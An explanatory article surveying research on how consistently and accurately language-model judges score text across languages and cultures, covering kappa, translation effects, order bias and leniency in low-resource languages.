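# How reliable AI judges are across languages and cultures

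## What is an AI judge, and what would make it reliable in every language?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or labels the output of another model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, summaries and advice that a simple program can't mark right or wrong. People can grade this work, but that is slow and expensive, so developers began using language models to do it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with those of human raters. GPT-4 and the humans agreed more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

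That test was in English, and so is most of the work that followed. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They found 650 papers that mention using language models as judges, and 33 of them dealt with several languages or with languages that have little data. An English result carries over to Swahili only if the judge reads Swahili well enough and uses its scores the same way in both languages, and a judge can meet either condition without meeting the other.

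### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives a task, an answer to it and a rubric, meaning the written criteria for grading. Sometimes it also receives a reference answer, a model solution to compare against. It returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written comment. The prompt that Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used for question answering is typical: it assigns the model the role of evaluator, lists the criteria, and asks for "correct" or "incorrect" with a justification of at most two sentences. Fu and Liu kept these instructions in English and filled in the name of the language under test. An invented example on the same pattern:

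| Part | English version | Swahili version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge whether this answer to a question in English is correct. | Judge whether this answer to a question in Swahili is correct. |
| Question | What is the capital of Tanzania? | Mji mkuu wa Tanzania ni upi? |
| Answer | The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. | Mji mkuu wa Tanzania ni Dar es Salaam. |
| Reference answer (optional) | Dodoma | Dodoma |
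| Right verdict | incorrect | incorrect |

Dar es Salaam is Tanzania's largest city and its former capital, so the mistake is easy to make. If the prompt includes the reference answer, the judge only has to compare two names; otherwise, its verdict depends on what the model has learned about Tanzania. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

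The example shows pointwise judging, where the judge assesses one answer on its own. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging can pick up small differences that separate scores may miss, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. Pointwise judging needs only one judgment per answer, though Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

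A reward model is trained to score answers so that developers can use the scores to train another model. It usually works without a rubric and learns its standards from training data, typically pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. It outputs only a number, on a scale specific to that model. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and prompted judges on the same material and found that they shared some faults.

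AI judges are used to rank models, to train them and to check their safety. To rank models, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, built a model for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-chat choose between its answers and those of rival systems on 1,000 reading questions. GPT-5-chat preferred the 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model to Google's larger Gemma-3 27B in 66.5 percent of comparisons, but this result favors the Chichewa model only if GPT-5-chat can tell good Chichewa from bad. In training, the model produces answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To check safety, a developer blocks any response that scores below a cutoff, or uses a judge to sort the results of red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists red-teaming and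 automatic quality gates among the now-routine uses of judges.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little text or labelled data (text to which people have added the right answers) for training models. Most papers that need a more precise definition use the six classes that Joshi, Santy and colleagues set out in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

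| Class | Data available in 2020 | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | Swahili, Zulu | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
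| 4 | Very much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The scheme predates modern language models, as Zamir and colleagues point out, and today's models learn mostly from web text, which a count of catalogued datasets does not measure. The classes are a poor match for the word counts in *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. Indonesian, in class 3, has 60.3 billion words, while Standard Arabic, in class 5, has 32.8 billion. Basque, in class 4, has 0.71 billion, not much more than the 0.57 billion for Swahili, in class 2. Zamir and colleagues therefore sort languages by word count alone. Their low-resource tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion words, which would include both Basque and Swahili on the FineWeb2 figures. Indonesian and Standard Arabic would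 share the tier above.

Researchers who keep the old classes still disagree about which ones are low-resource. Doğruöz and colleagues count classes 0 to 3, whereas *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, counts only classes 0 to 2 and calls class 3 mid-resource. Of the 33 papers in the survey by Doğruöz and colleagues, 19 cover at least one low-resource language if class 3 is included, but only 13 do if it is excluded. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 earlier papers, found no common definition. Besides data, their criteria included money and politics, the supply of speakers and experts, and how much say a community has in the technology built for it. A finding about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to use without knowing which languages the researchers tested.

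### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose a judge grades the same answers in English and in Swahili. It is consistent across languages if it gives each answer the same verdict in both. It is accurate if its verdicts match the gold labels, which are the verdicts the testers treat as correct. The table below shows invented verdicts from two judges on four answers to the question "What is the capital of this country?"

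| Answer | Gold label | Judge A, English | Judge A, Swahili | Judge B, English | Judge B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania: Dodoma | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Kenya: Nairobi | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Tanzania: Dar es Salaam | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Nigeria: Lagos | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect | correct |

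Judge A accepts whichever city is largest, so it is perfectly consistent across the two languages but wrong three times out of four in each. Judge B changes its verdict on Lagos when the language changes, but it is still the better choice. Fu and Liu note that their own measurements have the same limitation, because uniformly incorrect verdicts also produce high consistency.

Accuracy figures also need careful reading because they depend on which answers the testers chose. Fu and Liu gave their judges only reference answers, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100 percent. They left out wrong answers because it is hard to obtain ones that match across many languages.

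An AI judge's accuracy is how often it matches gold labels. This differs from its agreement with native speakers, although papers often report the two together. Gold labels may come from an answer key, or from English-speaking raters whose verdicts the testers reused for a translation. A Swahili answer that has its facts right but reads like a word-for-word translation from English would pass under an answer key, but a native speaker may well mark it down. Native speakers also differ among themselves, for instance in how well they know a text's dialect, so an agreement rate is meaningful only if the researchers describe the reference pool, the people whose ratings serve as the standard. In the survey by Doğruöz and colleagues, 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, two checked only its internal consistency, and eight did not check it at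 all.

Finally, a reliable judge should use the same scale in every language, so that a 4 out of 5 always means the same quality. Zhou and colleagues gave four prompted judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) the same instructions and responses in 23 languages. Average scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Two models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points, depending on the model and the kind of task.

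Pairwise tests cannot detect a shift of this kind. If the judge adds a fixed bonus *b* to every score in Ukrainian, two answers that deserve *x* and *y* receive *x* + *b* and *y* + *b*. The difference is still *x* − *y*, so the better answer still wins. But a safety filter compares *x* + *b* with a fixed cutoff, so the bonus can decide whether an answer passes. Zhou and colleagues found such a case with the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B and a loaded question about free speech and hate speech. The model ranked the better response first in both English and Ukrainian, but the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

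Equal average scores do not prove that a judge is consistent, either. If a judge scores half the Swahili answers too high and the other half too low, its average can match the English one even though most of the individual scores are wrong.

### Kappa and rank correlation

Two raters who hand out labels at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

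A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Judge B in the table gives the same verdict in English and Swahili on three of the four answers, so observed agreement is 0.75. It labels half the answers "correct" in English and three quarters in Swahili. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 for "correct" plus 0.5 × 0.25 for "incorrect", or 0.5 in total. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

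This is Cohen's version, for two raters. Fleiss' version handles more, and Fu and Liu use it by treating each language as a rater, so one model's verdicts in German and in Thai count as coming from two different raters. If a judge calls an answer correct in seven languages and incorrect in three, its verdicts match in 24 of the 45 possible pairs of languages, or 53 percent. Observed agreement is the average of that share over all answers, and chance agreement is calculated from how common each label is overall. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few changed verdicts can lower kappa sharply.

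Kappa measures agreement between any raters, so it can describe quite different properties, such as a judge's consistency across languages or its agreement with the gold labels. Judge A has a kappa of 1 between its English and Swahili verdicts, but a kappa of −0.5 with the gold labels.

For scores, researchers often report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists put the same items in the same order. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web pages and the average score their four reward models gave it, meaning that scarcer languages tended to get higher scores. Because only order counts, a judge that adds half a point to every Swahili answer can still have a perfect rank correlation with Swahili-speaking raters.

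### Knowing a language and knowing a culture

Linguistic competence is the ability to read and assess text in a language, and cultural competence is knowledge of how the people who use it live and what they expect. A judge can have one without the other. In Tanzania, for example, a young person greets an elder with "shikamoo", while "mambo" is for friends. If an answer in faultless Swahili advises a visitor to greet her host's grandmother with "mambo", a judge that reads Swahili well but has no knowledge of the custom will pass it. Another judge with weak Swahili may have picked up the custom from English travel writing, and would catch the same mistake in an English answer. Doğruöz and colleagues treat the two competences as dimensions that can vary independently, and *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) likewise lists a judge's cultural assumptions separately from its competence and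 its calibration in a language.

Translated tests mainly measure linguistic knowledge. One question in Zheng and colleagues' English benchmark asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Translated into Swahili, it tests whether a judge can assess Swahili prose, but not whether the judge knows about East Africa. The amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to cultural knowledge. In *FineWeb2*, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script draw more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model trained on such a collection could plausibly learn a language's grammar but very little about how its speakers bargain, joke or mourn.

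## Does the verdict change when only the language changes?

The most direct test is to give a judge the same content in several languages and compare its verdicts. Fu and Liu did this in 2025 with five judges, all of which newer models have since overtaken: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and three models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B. Aya Expanse's developer trained it specifically for multilingual use. The test material came from five parallel datasets, in which every item exists in each language.

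| Dataset | What the judge assessed | Items per language | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | Answers to reading questions | 1,191 | 11 |
| MGSM | Answers to mathematics questions | 250 | 10 |
| WMT23 | Translations | 196 | 8 |
| WikiLingua | Summaries | 142 | 18 |
| XDailyDialog | Replies in a dialogue | 996 | 4 |

Together the datasets cover 25 languages. Each judge marked every answer as correct or incorrect, and separately graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu put the average Fleiss' kappa across languages at about 0.3, and later papers often repeat that figure. The values in their main results table average less, 0.24 for the correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Lower values for the grades are expected because the standard form of Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5.

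How closely judges' verdicts matched their English ones varied by language and task. On the reading questions, the kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its Spanish or German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the mathematics questions, Fu and Liu report a kappa of only 0.002 between Llama-3.3's English and Telugu verdicts. On summaries, kappa with English reached 0.8 for some languages. Fu and Liu conclude that judges are least consistent in low-resource languages. They count Arabic among these, although it is in the highest-resource of the six classes described above.

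Larger models did not reliably grade more consistently. Fu and Liu compared versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found no steady trend in consistency. On translations, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the 72-billion one. The largest Aya Expanse model was more consistent than the smaller ones, but only slightly on translations.

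They also found no clear benefit from multilingual training, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single multilingual model, which differs from the others in much more than its training data. That model, Aya Expanse, has an average yes/no kappa of 0.27, the same as Qwen-2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size, and well above Llama-3.3's 0.16.

### What a kappa of 0.3 means here

With only correct answers in the test, chance agreement is high and kappa is hard to interpret. Fu and Liu do not report how often the verdicts matched, but anyone can work it out from the share of "correct" verdicts and the kappa. For GPT-3.5 on XQuAD, these are 97.67 percent and 0.14. Adding up both labels, chance agreement is:

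0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954

Turning the kappa formula around then gives the observed agreement:

0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) = 0.961

For a randomly chosen answer and pair of languages, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in both languages about 96 percent of the time. The same calculation works for the other judges. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from Fu and Liu's results, but Fu and Liu don't report those figures themselves.

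| Judge and dataset | "Correct" verdicts | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | Chance that a rejected answer is also rejected in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.67% | 0.14 | 95% | 96% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3, XQuAD | 79.03% | 0.07 | 67% | 69% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.57% | 0.54 | 55% | 79% | 70% |

GPT-4o on summaries has a much higher kappa than GPT-3.5 on reading questions, but a lower rate of actual agreement. Both measures are correct, though GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.14 does not mean that its verdicts often changed with the language.

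Much of Fu and Liu's finding still holds. Actual agreement on yes/no verdicts averages about 78 percent across all 25 combinations of judge and dataset, and falls to 58 percent for Llama-3.3 on translations. In the other 22 percent or so of cases, the judge accepted an answer in one language and rejected it in another. Since all the answers were correct, the rejection must be wrong.

The low kappas are also informative, as the last column of the table shows. When GPT-3.5 rejected a correct answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only 16 percent of the time. Its few errors were scattered, which suggests that something other than the content caused them. GPT-4o rejected many more summaries, but largely the same ones in each language. It may simply have applied a stricter standard, as Fu and Liu suspect.

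The low kappas in particular languages need the same caution, since they may reflect near-universal approval rather than many changed verdicts.

### Adding wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to include wrong answers, which Fu and Liu did in a later study with Fan, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). They took multiple-choice exam questions available in 23 languages and presented each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. The judge saw the question with all four options and had to accept or reject the proposed answer. Because half the answers were wrong, chance agreement for a competent judge is near 50 percent, which is low enough for kappa to vary meaningfully.

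The judges tested were OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Jev, a cheaper kind of model that outputs only the probability of each possible verdict.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Qwen3.8-27B agreed with itself less often than GPT-3.5 did on XQuAD, yet its kappa is more than four times as high. Nearly all of that contrast comes from the mix of right and wrong answers in the two tests. (The two columns measure slightly different things, because the percentages compare each language only with English.)

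On this evidence, language barely affects the best current judge when it checks exam answers. But exam questions are a favorable case because each has one right option, and a judge that can answer the question correctly can hardly misgrade a response in any language it can process.

The cheaper judges are weak in particular languages. Jev's agreement with English fell to 77.5 percent in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, but stayed at 96.8 percent in Albanian. The dataset's makers class both languages as low-resource, so that label alone does not predict where a judge will fail.

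Because the test includes wrong answers, it also shows which way the verdicts move. In low-resource languages, 10.5 percent of Jev's verdicts went from right in English to wrong in the other language, and only 1.4 percent went from wrong to right. Most of the new errors, 8.25 of the 10.5 points, were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English and now accepted. The corresponding figure for GPT-6.1 was 1.03 points. Fu and Liu's original test could not have detected this kind of error. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong option and Qwen3.8-27B rejected the right one, although both had judged the two options correctly in English.

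### One test in English, Chinese and a mixture

Judges more often choose between two pieces of free text than mark exam answers right or wrong. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* tested whether language affects these choices, using a procedure called Judge-LS. It starts from LLMBar, a set of 419 English items, each with an instruction, two responses and a gold label for the response that follows the instruction better. In 319 of the items, the worse response is designed to mislead, for example by being well written but slightly off the task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini rewrote every item in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English that a bilingual engineer might use. It was told to keep every mistake in the responses, because repairing the worse response would make the gold label meaningless.

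Four judges, all small or fast models from 2025 and 2026, then chose the better response in each version, with the two responses shown in both orders. In the table, a tie counts as half right, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict differed from the English one.

| Judge | Accuracy: English | Chinese | Mixed | Flip rate: Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed by swapping the order, English only |
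|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

All four judges were most accurate in English, although a separate test found no general preference for answers written in English. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of verdicts changed when only the language changed. The misleading items do not fully explain these changes, because on the 100 ordinary items the judges averaged 92.7 percent accuracy in English and still changed 12.9 percent of their verdicts in Chinese.

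As the last column shows, the judge's verdict changes about as often when it reads the same two English responses in the opposite order as when the whole item is in Chinese. Judges are unstable on close comparisons, and a change of language is one of several things that can change their verdicts.

Unlike changes in order, changes in language mostly flip verdicts in one direction, from right to wrong. Between English and Chinese, about 10 percent of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts went from right to wrong and about 4 percent from wrong to right, as calculated from its accuracy and flip rate. Significance tests rule out an even split between the two kinds of change for every judge, in both Chinese and the mixture. A tester can cancel the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders, but that doesn't recover the accuracy lost when the language changes.

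The two problems also compound. Across the judges, swapping the order changed an average of 12.1 percent of verdicts in English, 14.9 percent in Chinese and 18.1 percent in the mixture. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate more than doubled, from 10.3 percent in English to 22.2 percent in the mixture. Someone who tests a judge for order effects only in English will therefore underestimate them elsewhere.

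Another useful baseline is to ask the judge the same question again in the same language. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, collected several verdicts on each item and counted the item as solved if at least one was right. The share of solved items kept rising as they added verdicts from different languages, but soon levelled off when they added repeated verdicts in one language. This suggests that a judge's verdicts vary more between languages than between repeats, so random noise doesn't fully explain the variation. However, their main judge was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It also translated the items itself, and its mistranslations may account for some of the variation.

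Fu and Lu's kappa values are best disregarded. In a test on short stories where right and wrong answers were equally common, GPT-4.1 judged 94.6 percent of the answers correctly. Even if it never made the same mistake in two languages, its kappa would be at least about 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29.

### How much is the translator's doing?

A flip counts against the judge only if the translation left the comparison unchanged. Judge-LS checked this mechanically, by looking for missing fields, sharply shortened texts and changed numbers. The check flagged 19 items, and without them the flip rates were still 9.1 to 13.8 percent. But no bilingual person reviewed the translations, and no mechanical check would detect a mistake that the translator had corrected. Some instructions may also be impossible to translate. Listing words that begin with a certain letter, for example, has no obvious Chinese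 equivalent, so a judge may be right to change its verdict. GPT-4.1 Mini was both the translator and one of the four judges.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model translated the test. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-JudgeBench, a collection of more than 60,000 comparisons in 25 languages. Each comparison shows an image or chart with two answers to a question about it, and the judge picks the better answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the text from English, and the images stayed the same. Laskar and colleagues then repeated part of the test with weaker translators. The accuracy of the judge Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8 percent with Gemini 3 Pro to 64.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 58.1 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

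That is a loss of almost 11 points with no change to the judge, and it is larger than any gap between English and Chinese in Judge-LS. Poor translation also made judges look more uneven across languages. For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, the variance of accuracy rose from 1.6 to 13.2. The ranking of the judges stayed the same, which Laskar and colleagues take as a sign that the differences between judges are real. But when a study uses only one translator, it is impossible to tell how much of any gap between languages is due to the judge.

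With the best translator, the strongest of the 22 judges was steady. On the general image questions, GPT-5 was right 81.7 percent of the time in English and between 80.6 and 82.5 percent in every language. Most of the others did worst in Kazakh, the one language in the set that Laskar and colleagues call low-resource. Qwen3-VL-32B, which averaged 68.8 percent, dropped to 62.0 percent there, and Gemma-3-27B went from 50.2 percent in English to 40.1 percent in Kazakh. (On the charts, the gold labels were GPT-5's own verdicts, so that part of the test measures agreement with GPT-5.)

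The results on model size are mixed, as they were in Fu and Liu. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were more accurate, but their accuracy varied more between languages, with a variance of 3.3 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 1.6 for the 2-billion one. In the GPT-5 family, however, accuracy varied least for the full model and most for the smallest version. As in Judge-LS, the order of the answers mattered more outside English. The average effect of order roughly doubled for the InternVL-3.5 and Gemma-3 families, and rose from 11.0 to 14.4 points for Qwen3-VL.

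A judge can be about equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts. MM-JudgeBench reports how often a judge was right in each language, but not whether it was right about the same items. GPT-5 scored 81.7 percent in English and 80.6 percent in Kazakh. Its verdicts differed on about 1 percent of all comparisons if its errors overlapped as much as possible, and on about 38 percent if they did not overlap at all. The true figure is presumably nearer the low end, but confirming that would require a count of changed verdicts. Laskar and colleagues show one such change, by a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Asked in English about a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, it rejected the answer that described an inscription that is not in the picture. Asked in French, it preferred that answer and praised its detail.

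### Text written separately in each language

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues directly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, without translation. The dialogues covered the same range of industries, problems and lengths in each language. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence. Because the dialogues differ between languages, Chung and Freienthal could not count flips. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's, to check whether the judge ranked the six models in the same order in each language.

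For grammar, readability and fluency, the ranking hardly changed, and tau was 0.70 or higher between any two of the three languages. For coherence, the paper reports tau values around zero and concludes that a judge's assessment of whether a conversation is coherent does not carry over from one language to another.

The first result holds up, but the second is doubtful. The paper gives two different sets of tau values for coherence. Between Finnish and Hungarian, tau is −0.17 in the main text and 0.28 in the appendix. Neither value fits the paper's average scores, which put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini lead, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral follow, and Command-R and Llama-3.1-8B come last. Tau calculated from those averages is 0.8 or higher for every pair of languages. The top three models are also within 0.1 points of one another on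 a scale from 0 to 3, so small chance variations could reorder them.

The averages do show a scrambled order on another task, in which the judge had to guess the settings behind each dialogue, such as the industry and the customer's problem. But GPT-5-mini did poorly on the harder parts of this task in English too, and Chung and Freienthal attribute the instability to the task.

When texts are written separately in each language, their quality can change along with the language. GPT-5-mini gave Mixtral's grammar 1.63 out of 4 in Estonian and 2.32 in Finnish. GPT-5-mini may grade Estonian more harshly, or Mixtral may write Estonian less well. Three native speakers rated a sample of the Estonian dialogues and found them mostly coherent but stiff, with phrases that sounded translated from English. No native speakers rated the Finnish or Hungarian dialogues, so we can't tell from the scores which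 explanation is right.

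## How much accuracy do judges lose outside English?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of native speakers or with gold labels, because a consistency test can't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right. In the studies below, the loss of agreement outside English ranges from almost none to most of it, depending on the judge, the language and which quality the judge is assessing.

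### Early comparisons with native speakers

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade about 7,300 texts in nine languages. The texts came from a writing application that also ran on GPT-4. Three human raters also graded each text, scoring it 0, 1 or 2 for natural wording, general quality and how well it followed the instructions.

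GPT-4's agreement with the raters' majority verdict, measured by F1 score, was 0.97 in English and 0.93 in German, but only 0.83 in Chinese, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of matching grades. Disagreement among the raters explains part of the drop, since their agreement with one another was about 0.9 in those three languages, compared with 0.98 in English.

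Even these figures overstate GPT-4's accuracy. Most of the texts were good, so a judge that always gave the top score would have matched the raters most of the time, and GPT-4 came close to doing that. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed about roughly a quarter of the texts, and GPT-4 gave almost all of those the top score. The pattern was similar in Czech and Japanese. Texts that divide raters are often mediocre, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 would miss many of the outputs that need work.

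Hada and colleagues conclude that judges may do worse in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. But the lowest-resource languages they tested were Czech, Italian and Portuguese, all in the second-highest of the six classes described earlier, so the study can't show how GPT-4 handles a language like Swahili.

The same group tried to fix both problems in a second study, *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4 write 100 summaries of news articles in each of ten languages, about half of them deliberately bad. Three native speakers rated each summary, and then GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 judged the same summaries. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4 with detailed instructions.

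| Language | Natural wording: raters with one another | GPT-4 with raters | Key content: raters with one another | GPT-4 with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Turkish | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
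| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The amount of text available in a language explains little of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4 judged natural wording well in Swahili but badly in Japanese, which has far more text. It agreed with the raters least in English when judging whether a summary covers the key content. With only 100 summaries per language, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful, but the drop in Bengali is far too large to be chance.

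GPT-3.5, the weakest judge overall, reached 0.44 on the wording of the Bengali summaries, twice GPT-4's figure. GPT-3.5 tended to give the middle score and GPT-4 the top one. The gap probably arose because native speakers often gave the middle score to wording that GPT-4 gave the top score.

In Swahili, GPT-4's agreement with the raters' majority verdict on key content is higher than the agreement between pairs of raters. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than a native speaker, because a majority verdict is less erratic than a single person's. The judges' reasons for their scores could also be poor. PaLM2 marked down one Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the passage, though a summary shouldn't add anything new.

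### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The largest of the early comparisons covers ten Indian languages. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write 20 questions in each language, without translating any from English, and collected answers from 30 models. GPT-4 and three human raters then compared pairs of answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie, and scored single answers for language, how well they did the task, and hallucinations (made-up content). The kappa values below are averages over the ten languages.

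| Task | Raters with one another | GPT-4 with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another when choosing between answers, but much less well when scoring them. The gap in scoring was largest in Bengali and Odia. Scoring is somewhat harder for people too, as most of the raters said, but agreement among the raters was only 0.05 lower for scoring than for choosing, while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.18 lower.

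Choosing between two answers should be easier than scoring one for a judge with a weak grasp of the language. A uniform bonus for one language cancels out when both answers are in that language. The judge also doesn't need a fixed idea of what a full-marks answer looks like in Odia, because it can compare the two answers.

Rankings are more robust still, because they average over many comparisons. In Marathi, GPT-4 agreed poorly with the raters on individual pairs, but the study had 1,452 comparisons between 12 models, enough for many of the errors to cancel out. GPT-4's final Marathi ranking was close to the raters', with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Averaged over the ten languages, tau was 0.76 for rankings based on choices and 0.65 for rankings based on scores. Bengali had the lowest values on both, 0.66 and 0.43. Choices didn't always give the more accurate ranking, since tau in Telugu was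 0.70 for choices and 0.91 for scores.

Averaging doesn't help if the judge repeatedly overlooks the same fault in the same model. For example, Watts and colleagues compared models in Telugu using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Human raters put Google's Gemma 7B at 784 and Meta's Llama-2 7B at 800, about equally bad. GPT-4 also put Llama-2 at 800, but it put Gemma at 1,261. With that gap, the usual Elo formula gives Gemma about 93 percent of the points in comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a point.

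Some of the gap arises because GPT-4 declares ties less often than the raters do. When the raters found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the raters. Picking a winner between two bad answers also hides that both are bad.

The study has no English comparison, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's disagreement comes from the language. The topic of the questions may also have contributed, since agreement was lower on local culture than on health and finance.

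### Why the scores run high

Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded more generously than the raters. It missed hallucinations and was worse than the raters at spotting grammatical mistakes in the Indian languages. The first study by Hada and colleagues found similar leniency, and Zhou and colleagues' reward models also gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web.

A possible explanation for all three is that a judge takes no points off for mistakes it doesn't notice, so the less it knows of a language, the higher it scores text in that language. If so, scores should be most inflated when the faults are in the language itself, such as wrong grammar or stilted wording, and least inflated when a judge can detect the faults from a few names and numbers. The results in *METAL* fit this in Bengali and Japanese, where GPT-4 judged content much more accurately than wording, but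 not in English or Turkish, where it judged wording more accurately.

A weak model can look strong in languages where its developer has no one to check its output. A developer who compares average scores may conclude that a chatbot writes Bengali as well as Hindi, only because the judge missed more of the mistakes in Bengali.

### Benchmarks with gold labels

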